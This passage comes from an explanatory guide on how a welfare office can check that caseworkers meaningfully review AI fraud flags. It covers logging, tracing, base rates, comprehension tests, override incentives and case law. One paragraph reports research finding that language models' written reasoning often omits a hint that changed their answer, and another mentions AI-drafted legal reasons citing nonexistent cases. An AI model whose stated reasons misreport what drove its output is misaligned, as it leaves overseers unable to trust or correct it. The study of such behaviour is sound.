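| Documents | One arrived late | 5 |
| Total | | 75 |

Elena is 20 points over the threshold, so removing a single factor would reverse the flag only if that factor is worth more than 20 points. The address is the only factor that is. Without it, she would score 45 and nobody would have looked at her application.

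A caseworker who can see this table would first check the source and date of the address record, find that the copy predates the tenancy agreement in the file, and look Elena up in the live register. But if the screen shows only "address mismatch, 30 points", without the record's date, she may well conclude that Elena lied about where she lives.

Correcting the address doesn't prove that the rest of the form is true. The caseworker may still want to ask about the 6% gap in income, and a phone call would probably be enough.

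An engineer who repeated the run on the January data would get 75 again and report that the system was working properly. If the office had overwritten the January copy with a newer one, the engineer would get 45 and could not explain why Elena was flagged.

### What the office has to keep

| Grade | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Inputs as they stood; version of the model; for a language model, also the prompt version, settings and any documents it retrieved |
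| Tracing | All of the above, plus the points or weights, the threshold in force, the source and date of each input, and the screen the reviewer saw |
| Independent conclusion | The original file as it stood, including documents the system never used, and a record of when the reviewer first saw the output |

Retrieved documents are easy to forget, but a system that looks up the benefit rules before drafting a recommendation may find a newer version next month and draft something different. The screen matters because the date of Elena's address record could be in a log that the caseworker cannot open. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) use the term "decision–action lineage" for the complete chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the effect on the person.

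The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. These purposes all concern how the system behaves in general. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and these include the input data behind each match and the identity of the people who verified it. A welfare office's logs could therefore satisfy Article 12 without showing what information the system had about Elena's address.

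The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes a parallel duty for providers to keep the logs under their own control. Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Both terms describe the data as a whole, so a copy of the register can be representative of the town and still hold the wrong address for one woman. Like the oversight duties, these duties will apply to welfare systems only from December 2027.

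Six months is too short if applicants can appeal for longer. The office should keep the records for a flagged case at least until the deadline for any challenge has passed, and justify that period, because data protection law also limits how long it may hold personal data. It should also record who reviewed the case. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart when they need a named reviewer and a record of that person's authority.

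### Where tracing breaks down

Subtracting Elena's address points works because the score is a sum. Many systems are more complicated, and even a small change to the example can make subtraction fail.

Suppose the vendor decides that an address mismatch is suspicious only alongside a new bank account, since the two together may indicate identity theft. The new model gives 30 points for the combination and none for the mismatch alone. Everything else stays the same, so Elena still scores 75. How many of her points are due to the address?

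One method removes each factor in turn and measures how far the score drops. Removing the address mismatch lowers the score by 30, and removing the new bank account lowers it by 45 (30 for the combination and 15 for the account itself). Together with the drops for the other factors, these add up to 105, although the score is 75.

Another popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference that each one makes. The address adds nothing if it comes before the bank account and 30 points if it comes after, so it gets 15. The bank account gets 30. The contributions now add up to 75, which would tempt a vendor to put them on the caseworker's screen.

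The caseworker knows that Elena is 20 points over the threshold. She sees a Shapley value of 15 points for the address and concludes that correcting it could not change the outcome, so she moves on. But the correction would lower Elena's score to 45, which is below the threshold. Both methods are arithmetically correct. Shapley values divide the credit for the score among the records, so the caseworker cannot use them to find out what would happen if one record were wrong. She needs the first method for that.

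Real models may have hundreds of inputs that interact in this way, and the results also depend on what replaces a factor when it is removed. The replacement could be the value for an average applicant, or for an applicant with nothing suspicious on file. A list of "top factors" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says which method and replacement values produced it.

The most dependable alternative is to correct the record and run the system again. This works on any model, however complicated, that the vendor allows the office to rerun. But it tests only the changes that somebody thinks to try, so it can't find a combination of errors that nobody suspects. If the system gives different answers to the same input, as language models can, the office has to run each version of the record several times and compare how often the recommendation changes.

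### Reasons that a language model gives

It seems easier for the caseworker to ask a language model for its reasons in plain English. The answer will usually be fluent and sensible, but it may not be faithful. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it corresponds to the variables that actually affected the output, as Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) explain in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. One of the doctors they interviewed said that seeing the variables a model used would make them trust it more, but that trust would be misplaced if the list of variables were wrong.

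Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two language models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In most cases where the hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Newer models have since replaced both, and exam questions differ greatly from benefit files. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that the office's system fails at the same rate.

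The design transfers much better than the result. An assessor could take closed files on which the system recommended suspension, remove the fact it gave as its main reason, and run the files again. If the system still recommends suspension just as often, that fact was probably not necessary to the recommendation. The assessor could also insert an irrelevant remark, such as a note from a former caseworker who "had a bad feeling" about the applicant. If the system then recommends suspension more often but never mentions the note, the caseworker can't use its stated reasons to trace what the recommendation rests on.

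The caseworker can still use the stated reasons as a list of things to check. If the draft states that Elena failed to declare a job, the caseworker can check this against the payroll record, regardless of how the system produced the statement. But a caseworker who checks only the stated reasons may confirm all of them and never discover the note that changed the recommendation.

Critics can fairly object that people are no better at explaining their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain the choice. Most failed to notice, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. A caseworker's account of why she suspended a payment may be just as unreliable, and nobody requires her to identify the brain activity behind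 her decision.

The objection is right about people, so an assessor should also be wary of a reviewer's own explanations (whether her written reasons show that she engaged with the case is a later question). But it doesn't justify giving up on tracing what the system's result rests on. The office can easily run the system a hundred times with one fact changed, and it would be odd to skip that test because a caseworker can't forget a file and decide it afresh.

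### What the applicant is entitled to be told

European law considers reconstruction from the perspective of the person affected. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford €10 a month. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the company gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

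An Austrian federal court decided in 2019 that this was not enough, but the company provided nothing more, and CK went to court in Vienna to enforce the decision. The Vienna court noticed that the information she had received indicated very good credit standing, although the assessment used against her had evidently been unfavourable, so the information did not explain the refusal.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert said it should disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said that the company should provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify this information.

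The EU judges instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system is no excuse for withholding an explanation. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score the company disclosed differed from the assessment that was actually used, the company also had to explain why.

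For Elena, a good explanation would be "Your form and our copy of the register show different addresses. If they had matched, we would not have flagged your application." She can act on that immediately. The caseworker and the assessor need something closer to the expert's list, because they have to check whether the explanation is true.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a company must give information it considers protected to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR does not allow a national rule that normally excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling helps applicants and regulators, but it doesn't give a caseworker a right to inspect a vendor's model. Her office has to secure that access in the contract, preferably before it buys the system.

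The case also shows how long a dispute can last. More than five years passed between the Austrian federal court's decision and the EU ruling. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have had none left to explain by the time of the ruling.

The right in CK's case concerns solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader because it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those in which a human played a real part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

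Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right. It adds quite a lot in the welfare office's case, although a commentary published by AlgoSoc shortly before the Act was adopted questioned how much it would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. Elena can rely on the GDPR if the caseworker's involvement is a token and on Article 86 if it is genuine, so the office has a duty to explain either way.

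It is less clear how detailed the explanation must be. "Our system flagged your claim and a caseworker confirmed it" arguably describes the system's role, but it would not help Elena find the old address. The consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the explanation would have to include the address.

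It is also uncertain when people can use the right. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed parts of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that define high-risk systems are postponed. An office that receives a request before those rules apply could plausibly refuse it, though it would be wise to check whether it could answer.

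### A test with closed files

An assessor can test reconstruction directly by giving caseworkers closed files and asking them to explain the outputs.

1. Pick about 20 flagged cases that the caseworker did not handle herself. Include several where a record was wrong and several where no single change would have reversed the flag.
2. Restore what the original reviewer could see, including the screen and the file as they stood on the day. The caseworker gets no help from the vendor or the technical team.
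3. Ask her to name the factors that contributed most, say where each record came from, and identify one change that would have reversed the output, or say that there was none.
4. Rerun the system with the change she named and see whether the flag disappears. For a language model, run it several times.

A complex model may have more than one correct answer, so the assessor should accept any realistic change that reverses the result in the rerun. The cases that no single change would reverse are there to catch guesswork. In an additive score like Elena's, a caseworker who always names the largest factor will be right whenever any single factor is enough, even if she understands nothing about the threshold.

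No regulator has set a pass mark. Twenty files are too few to distinguish a caseworker who succeeds 80% of the time from one who succeeds 90%, but they are enough to reveal an office where hardly anyone succeeds. The wrong answers are more informative than the total score, particularly if several caseworkers miss the same outdated record.

Someone with full access to the logs and the model should attempt the same files. If this expert can't identify the change that would reverse the result either, the office has not kept enough information or the system can't be traced, and further training for caseworkers will not help. If the expert succeeds and the caseworkers fail, the assessor should compare what each of them could see. The date of the register copy, for example, may be in the logs but missing from the screen, which is easy to fix. Or it may have been on the screen, but the caseworkers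 didn't understand what it meant.

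## Does the reviewer understand what the result means?

Suppose the office improves its screen so that the caseworker sees every factor in Elena's score, with its points, source and date. The caseworker can now trace the result, but she may still believe that most people the system flags are cheating. That would be a failure of comprehension, the second condition.

People can misread even a complete record. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates the step-by-step text that two language models wrote while solving school maths problems. In each of 50 questions, participants picked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one, meaning that the model would have written something different without the earlier one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A scientific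 background, experience with AI and extra time made no detectable difference.

The task was peculiar because the influential sentence was sometimes filler such as "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a caseworker rarely needs to know which sentence of a draft led to which. Still, it matters for an assessor that on half of the questions at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time. The caseworkers in an office may likewise all read a screen the same way and be wrong.

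To understand a flag, the caseworker has to know:

- what the system predicts;
- how often it is right for cases like this one;
- what it cannot see;
- when it tends to fail.

A reviewer can easily misread what a flag means. The office's system looks for irregular applications. An applicant who misremembers his monthly income has submitted one, but he may still be entitled to the full payment. So a flag can be correct without being a reason to stop the payment.

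### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 50 of the month's 1,000 applications are irregular. The system flags 80% of those, which is 40. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. That makes 135 flags, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct.

Suppose the caseworker has read in the vendor's brochure that the system "detects 80% of irregular applications", and concludes that a flagged application has an 80% chance of being irregular. She expects 108 of the 135 flagged applications to be irregular and 27 to be fine. In fact, 95 are fine. The brochure is accurate, but its 80% is the share of irregular applications that the system flags, whereas she needs the share of flagged applications that are irregular.

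The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, the share of applications that are irregular before review. Here it is 5%, so there are 19 regular applications for every irregular one. An irregular application is eight times as likely to be flagged (80% against 10%), so a flag raises the odds that an application is irregular from 1:19 to 8:19. That is 8 chances in 27, or 30% again. In a city where 20% of applications are irregular, about 67% of the same system's flags would be correct. The office therefore can't use the figure from another of the vendor's customers.

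Educated people often make this mistake. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals a similar question about a medical test, and only 11 got it right.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The system handles 895 of the 1,000 applications correctly, so the vendor can truthfully call it 89.5% accurate, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate. The office's system is still useful, because a flagged application is six times as likely to be irregular as an average one. That 30% chance is high enough to justify opening the file, but far too low to justify stopping someone's income without doing so.

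The office has to measure the 30% itself, and it can easily get it wrong. If it counts a flag as right whenever the caseworker suspended the payment, and she suspends nearly every flagged payment because she believes the 80%, its records will appear to confirm her belief. Somebody has to establish what was true in a sample of cases without relying on the score or her decision.

### Cases like Elena's

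The 30% is an average over all flags, but Elena moved recently, and the system compares her address with an old copy of the register. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants moved recently, and that they are no more likely than anyone else to submit an irregular form.

| | Recent movers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 800 |
| Irregular | 10 | 40 |
| Irregular and flagged | 8 | 32 |
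| Regular but flagged | 57 | 38 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8 of 65 (12%) | 32 of 70 (46%) |

The totals are the same as before, but a caseworker who applies the 30% to everyone will be far too suspicious of Elena and not suspicious enough of applicants who have lived at one address for years.

No office can produce such a table for every kind of applicant, since many groups would contain only three or four flags a year. The caseworker can still predict many of the system's errors without one if she knows what information it lacks. Once she knows that the register copy dates from January, she can work out that it will be wrong about people who moved after that and people whose landlord registered them late, even though nobody has ever counted the late registrations.

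### Testing comprehension with predictions

Asking a caseworker whether she understands the system is a poor test, because someone who believes in the 80% will say yes. Researchers prefer to ask people what the system will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions, a distinction it takes from Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and then predict what happens when somebody changes the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) relates both to a larger aim, which is knowing when a model is likely to be right and where its limits lie. That aim needs a task of its own, so an assessor should set three:

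1. New cases. Show the caseworker files without their scores and ask which ones the system would flag.
2. Changed inputs. Show her a flagged file, change one fact, and ask whether the flag would remain.
3. Errors. Show her flagged files whose true outcome the office has established, and ask which flags were wrong. Also ask how many flags in every 100 she expects to be right.

If the test files are a random sample, a caseworker can score well without understanding the result. Always predicting "no flag" will be right for 86.5% of applications, and always answering "wrong" will be right for about 70% of flags. The assessor can prevent this by using equal numbers of flagged and unflagged applications, and equal numbers of right and wrong flags.

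Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that people can often complete them without engaging with the explanation, for instance by guessing to finish sooner (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*). Ross and colleagues also describe an older method in which researchers ask people to think aloud about a system, then subtract the number of inaccurate statements from the number of accurate ones. This is laborious, but a welfare office with six caseworkers could do it in a day and use the inaccurate statements to work out what to fix.

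### Do explanations help?

Vendors usually respond to concerns about comprehension by adding an explanation to the screen. The experimental record on this is discouraging.

The largest study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Each participant saw a model with either two inputs or eight, and saw either its formula or only its prediction. The models gave almost exactly the same predictions for the apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

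People who saw the simple formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates. They did not follow the model any more closely when it was right, although doing so would have improved their own estimates. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

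The error task deserves the most weight because the participants who did best at simulating the model were no better at catching its mistakes. They probably had so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. (Making their own estimate first also seemed to help people, which is relevant to engagement.) The participants were laypeople working for a few dollars, and the evidence on errors comes from two odd apartments, one of them invented. Still, it suggests that Elena's caseworker would gain more from a line reading "this applicant moved after our register copy was made" than from a fuller account of the points.

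Explanations in plain English have a different problem, which is that they can make people much more confident but only slightly more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variation. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the variation might be about a sports car. The volunteers then predicted again with the model's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

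Some of that confidence may come from having a second look, and with so few people the gain in accuracy could be noise. But more confidence with hardly more accuracy is bad for a welfare office, because a caseworker who feels more certain will probably ask fewer questions. Hong and Roth also found people who abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

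Each caseworker has to take the test herself, because a language model's answers don't show what she understands. Researchers increasingly use models as stand-ins for people in such tests, which might save an assessor time, but the results are unreliable. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns in its full title that these stand-ins "can bypass explanations". In Hong and Roth's study, the stand-in agreed with the human volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, when chance would give roughly half. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak stand-ins but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

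People can also misjudge exact rules, which should be less opaque than these systems. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 62 people whether a set of logical rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the rules worked, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed the team to lose. The average score was 45%. Half of the rule sets worked, so approving every set without reading it would have scored about 50%.

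Participants were usually right about rules that worked but, worryingly, usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the symbols into English made no detectable difference to accuracy, although people preferred it. The 13 participants who already knew this kind of logic were highly confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Checking robot rules is very different from reading a benefit score, and everyone was new to the task. But a caseworker asked to confirm a flag could easily do the same and stop at the first fact that supports it.

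The best case for explanations comes from *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared showing a language model's reasons as ordinary text with showing them as a diagram that links each claim to those that support or oppose it. Each of the 204 participants answered 15 puzzles, saw the model's reasons, and could then change their answer. The model was wrong on five of the puzzles.

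| Type of puzzle | Effect of the diagram, compared with text | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal logic | Followed wrong answers 14 percentage points less often; corrected errors 13 points more often | Text |
| Visual patterns | Rejected right answers 19 points more often; corrected errors 23 points less often | Diagram |

A diagram can therefore help people find a mistake in an argument, mainly in the harder verbal puzzles. Most welfare files are more like those puzzles than like visual patterns, so the office might reasonably try a diagram. However, every group in the study received an explanation, so the study can't show that either format is better than no explanation. In both kinds of puzzle, people preferred the format they did worse with, so a staff survey in which caseworkers call the new screen clear and helpful is very weak evidence that they understand it.

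### The Personal Understanding Statement

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. The person making the decision would write a Personal Understanding Statement, setting out what they understand so that others can challenge it. The statement is designed for people who decide whether to deploy the most advanced AI systems. They may receive a polished safety report, possibly written with AI, that nobody involved fully understands.

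The statement covers four things the decision-maker should understand. They should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict how it would behave under changed conditions, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. In the welfare office, the four things are roughly as follows.

| Object | In a frontier AI decision | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the system is safe to deploy | Why a flag is reliable enough to justify a closer look |
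| System in context | The system and its surroundings | What the score uses, and what happens after a flag |
| Decision in its frame | What the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong | What a wrongful suspension does to a tenant whose rent is due |
| Choice of frame | Why this decision rather than an alternative | Why the office suspends payment instead of phoning first |

The five capabilities apply well here. The tests above already include "predict", but "challenge" adds something new. The researchers suggest giving the decision-maker plausible but flawed automated output, and having them defend their case without automated help. Both would suit a caseworker. The second also helps because a language model could write a very convincing statement of understanding for anyone.

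The most useful part is a register of what the reviewer does not understand. For each entry, the reviewer records whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on it. Elena's caseworker may not know why the vendor set the address factor at 30 points, but that hardly matters if she checks the address herself. If she is about to suspend a payment because of payroll data and doesn't know how old the data is, she has to find out first or decide on other grounds.

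It would be unreasonable to follow the full procedure for 135 decisions a month. A caseworker could instead write one short statement for each version of the system and revise it when something changes. She shouldn't have to defend the choice of frame, because she doesn't make it. An assessor should ask the manager who decided that a flag should lead to a suspension to defend that choice.

There is also very little evidence that the method works. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI risk, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tried their tests on people to see whether the tests reveal understanding. An office that adopts the statement is running an experiment, so it should compare the statements with caseworkers' results on the prediction tasks. If caseworkers who write excellent statements can't identify wrong flags,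 the statements are not good evidence of understanding.

### How much technical knowledge is enough?

There is a decent case that a reviewer should understand a system's logic, though some people think it is enough to know how to use the system and where its limits are. A list of limits contains only the failures that somebody has already found, so it won't help a caseworker when the vendor switches to a new payroll database and a new kind of error appears. A caseworker who knows how the system combines records has a chance of noticing the error. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people who knew the logic tended to score somewhat higher. The UK regulator's draft criteria also include understanding a system's logic.

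The case against requiring technical knowledge is that it helps less than one would expect. It didn't stop the specialists in that experiment from being confident when they were wrong, and it made no detectable difference in Levy and colleagues' study. Seeing the formula even made people worse at catching the overpriced apartment. An office that insists on statisticians will also have fewer reviewers, each with more files and less time for each.

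The caseworker needs to know which records the system consults, how old they are, and what raises or lowers a score, because she can infer new failures from those facts. She doesn't need to know how the vendor calculated the weights, because there she can rely on what Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference, trusting other people's understanding for reasons she can state. "Our audit team investigated 200 flags in June and 60 were right" is a good reason, while "The vendor tested it" is a weak one.

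Reviewers can also defer to people who are themselves deferring to someone else. A caseworker trusts her manager, the manager trusts the procurement team, and the procurement team trusted the brochure. The assessor should follow this chain until they find someone who can explain the evidence directly. If the office has no such person and can't reach one, training the caseworkers will not solve the problem.

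### Training

A course can correct caseworkers' false beliefs, such as the belief that a flag is 80% certain, but an office shouldn't expect it to make them sceptical, because training doesn't appear to prevent automation bias. Trainers should teach the correct figure in whole numbers ("of 135 people we flag, 40 have an irregular form"), because Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve such problems far more often with counts than with percentages.

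The rest of the course should consist largely of studying the system's mistakes. Siu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that practice in breaking rules may prepare people better than practice in writing them, and they point to auditing and quality assurance as professions to learn from. At the welfare office, caseworkers would spend the morning on 20 flags that turned out to be wrong, each trying to find the error before hearing the answer. Most vendor training instead demonstrates the system on cases where it works.

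Caseworkers also need to hear how their own cases ended. A caseworker who suspends a payment and never learns that the applicant won an appeal four months later can repeat the same error for years and grow more confident in it with experience.

The office should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the system. If the vendor starts counting an address mismatch only alongside a new bank account, as in the earlier example, many of the wrong flags on movers will disappear, and the flags that remain will mean something different. A caseworker who learned last year that she can usually disregard a flag on a recent mover would then be relying on outdated knowledge.

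## Could the reviewer realistically decide otherwise?

Suppose the caseworker has passed the first two tests. She knows that Elena's flag is based on an old address and that 88% of flags on recent movers are wrong, so she thinks the payment should continue. Under the third condition, realistic departure, she must be able to act on that view without more effort or risk than an ordinary employee would accept.

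Almost any office can show that its reviewer has the formal power to decide otherwise, because her job description mentions it and the software has a release button. Her realistic power depends on what happens when she presses that button. It has six parts: authority, time, independent information, a workable alternative, an equal burden of justification for agreeing and disagreeing, and no penalty for a reasonable override.

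According to the law blog Data Protection Report, the UK regulator (the ICO) said in a 2019 blog post that reviewers should have the authority to override the system, information that the system doesn't consider, and confidence that nobody will penalise them for overriding it. The five criteria in the ICO's 2026 draft leave out the point about penalties.

An assessor can usually find out that a part is missing from one document or one honest answer.

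| Part | Document that shows its absence | Answer that shows its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permissions list on which only managers can release a payment | "I'd have to ask my manager, and she's in on Thursdays." |
| Time | Staffing plan with six minutes per flag | "I read the file when it's quiet." |
| Independent information | Access rights limited to the data behind the score | "I see what the system sees." |
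| Workable alternative | Menu with only "suspend" and "release and close" | "I'd rather phone first, but there's no option for that." |
| Equal burdens | One click to agree, a two-page form to disagree | "Releasing someone takes me half an hour." |
| No penalty | Appraisal form that counts releases | "Nobody ever got into trouble for suspending." |

Independent information matters because a caseworker who sees only the system's data has little basis for disagreeing with it. The blog reports the ICO's example of a recruiter who interviews candidates face to face while the AI system counts their years of experience.

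The reviewer's need for a workable alternative is easy to overlook. The caseworker may be unsure about the 6% gap in Elena's income and want to ask her about it while the payment continues. If the software only lets the caseworker stop the payment or close the flag for good, the caseworker will probably stop the payment, because closing the flag means vouching for everything on the form.

An office may still discipline someone who releases payments without reading anything. But it should judge an override by what the caseworker knew at the time, since some careful releases will turn out badly.

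Documents and interviews can mislead, so the assessor should also time a caseworker as she releases a payment in a training copy of the software.

### The cost of disagreeing

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these parts combine. Suppose the caseworker considers only the personal disadvantages of each choice.

- p is the probability, in her view, that the flag is wrong and the payment should continue.
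- a is what it costs her to accept a wrong flag, such as a guilty conscience or an awkward appeal.
- o is what it costs her to override a right one, such as a reprimand.
- k is the extra effort that any override takes.

If she accepts the flag, her expected cost is p × a. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p) × o + k. Overriding is cheaper when

p > (o + k) / (a + o)

| Terms | a | o | k | She overrides above |
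|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office today | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 92% |
| No extra paperwork | 1 | 5 | 0 | 83% |
| No extra penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Equal costs, no extra effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Wrongful suspensions rarely come to light | 0.4 | 5 | 0.5 | Never |

Under the office's current terms, she would suspend Elena's payment while believing the flag was 88% likely to be wrong. Removing the extra paperwork would be enough to change that decision, and removing the extra penalty would lower the threshold further.

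In the last row, overriding a wrong flag is more trouble for the caseworker than accepting it. She could be certain that the flag was wrong and still be better off suspending the payment. Neither more training nor a better explanation on her screen would change that.

About 70% of flags are wrong, so if wrongly releasing a payment were as bad as wrongly suspending one, and neither choice took extra effort, she would release the average flagged payment unless the file gave her a reason to suspend it. That seems right for a system whose flags justify little more than a closer look.

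The office may have good reasons for a threshold other than 50%, but they should be based on the harm to the public and the applicant. Suppose stopping a tenant's income by mistake is three times as bad as paying someone a month's money by mistake, partly because the office can recover an overpayment. Leaving effort aside, the same formula then gives a threshold of 1 / (3 + 1), or 25%, whereas the office's incentives push the caseworker's threshold far in the other direction.

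Real caseworkers don't calculate like this, and many will go to some trouble for an applicant. But the system wrongly flags 95 people a month, and few employees will act against their own interests that often. An assessor can't measure a or o, but can ask which of the two mistakes anyone would find out about. A wrongly released payment may turn up in an audit with the caseworker's name on it, while a wrongly suspended one may be noticed only if the applicant appeals.

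### The time budget

Suppose the staffing plan allows the reviewer six minutes for each flag, or 13.5 hours a month for 135 flags. If a file takes 20 minutes to read, she needs 45 hours. In 13.5 hours she can read about 40 files properly, which leaves about 95 applicants whose flags she has no time to question.

The 45 hours cover only reading. If every release also takes half an hour of writing, and she correctly releases all 95 wrongly flagged applicants, she needs another 47.5 hours. She could avoid all of this writing by agreeing with the system.

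The 20 minutes should come from watching experienced caseworkers read a dozen files, including some thick ones, without a quota. The office's own average is a poor substitute because it reflects how fast people work under the current plan. (How long a caseworker actually spent on a particular file is evidence about engagement, the fourth condition.)

People who are short of time tend to change the task. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. It suited them better to look for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, concentrate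 on borderline grades, or choose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

The reaction is understandable, even though the time limit was artificial. Looking where errors are likely is a sensible way to check the quality of a grading system, but it doesn't provide an individual judgement for a student whose answers nobody read.

An office that can't find 45 hours could raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer people, or keep paying every flagged applicant until someone has read the file. The second option needs no extra staff, and the office bears the cost of its own backlog.

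### Fettering, delegation and *Loomis*

Long before AI, administrative law dealt with officials who follow a rule too rigidly. In English law and systems derived from it, a public body with a discretion must not "fetter" it by binding itself to a policy so tightly that it refuses to consider exceptions. In the leading case, *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, and the Board refused it a grant because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, even though it closely resembled a rule, because the Board had remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

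The welfare office may therefore use a threshold of 55 points as a guide. It would fetter its discretion if it told staff to suspend everyone above 55 whatever the applicant said, or if its software allowed no other choice. The assessor should check manuals for such instructions and the software for mandatory steps.

The doctrine doesn't bind private employers, and it doesn't apply where a statute requires a payment to stop and leaves nothing to decide. It works better against a written instruction than against an appraisal system that discourages exceptions without forbidding them.

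A related doctrine limits officials' power to hand their discretion to someone else. *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, an article by the Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, explains that Canadian law presumes against such delegation unless a statute expressly or implicitly allows it. In 2026, the Quebec Superior Court relied on the doctrine to set aside an arbitrator's rejection of a claim worth about $1.2 million. The arbitrator had used AI to draft his reasons, which cited four decisions that did not exist. The court accepted the use of AI for research and administrative tasks, but not for drafting the decision. The article describes nothing that prevented the arbitrator from reaching his own view, so an assessor would record the problem under engagement.

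*State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016) is the best-known American case on a score that a decision-maker may reject. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. The trial judge cited a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating violated due process, partly because the vendor kept its method secret.

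The Supreme Court ruled against him, allowing judges to consider the score but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge has to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies raise concerns about how it treats minority offenders.

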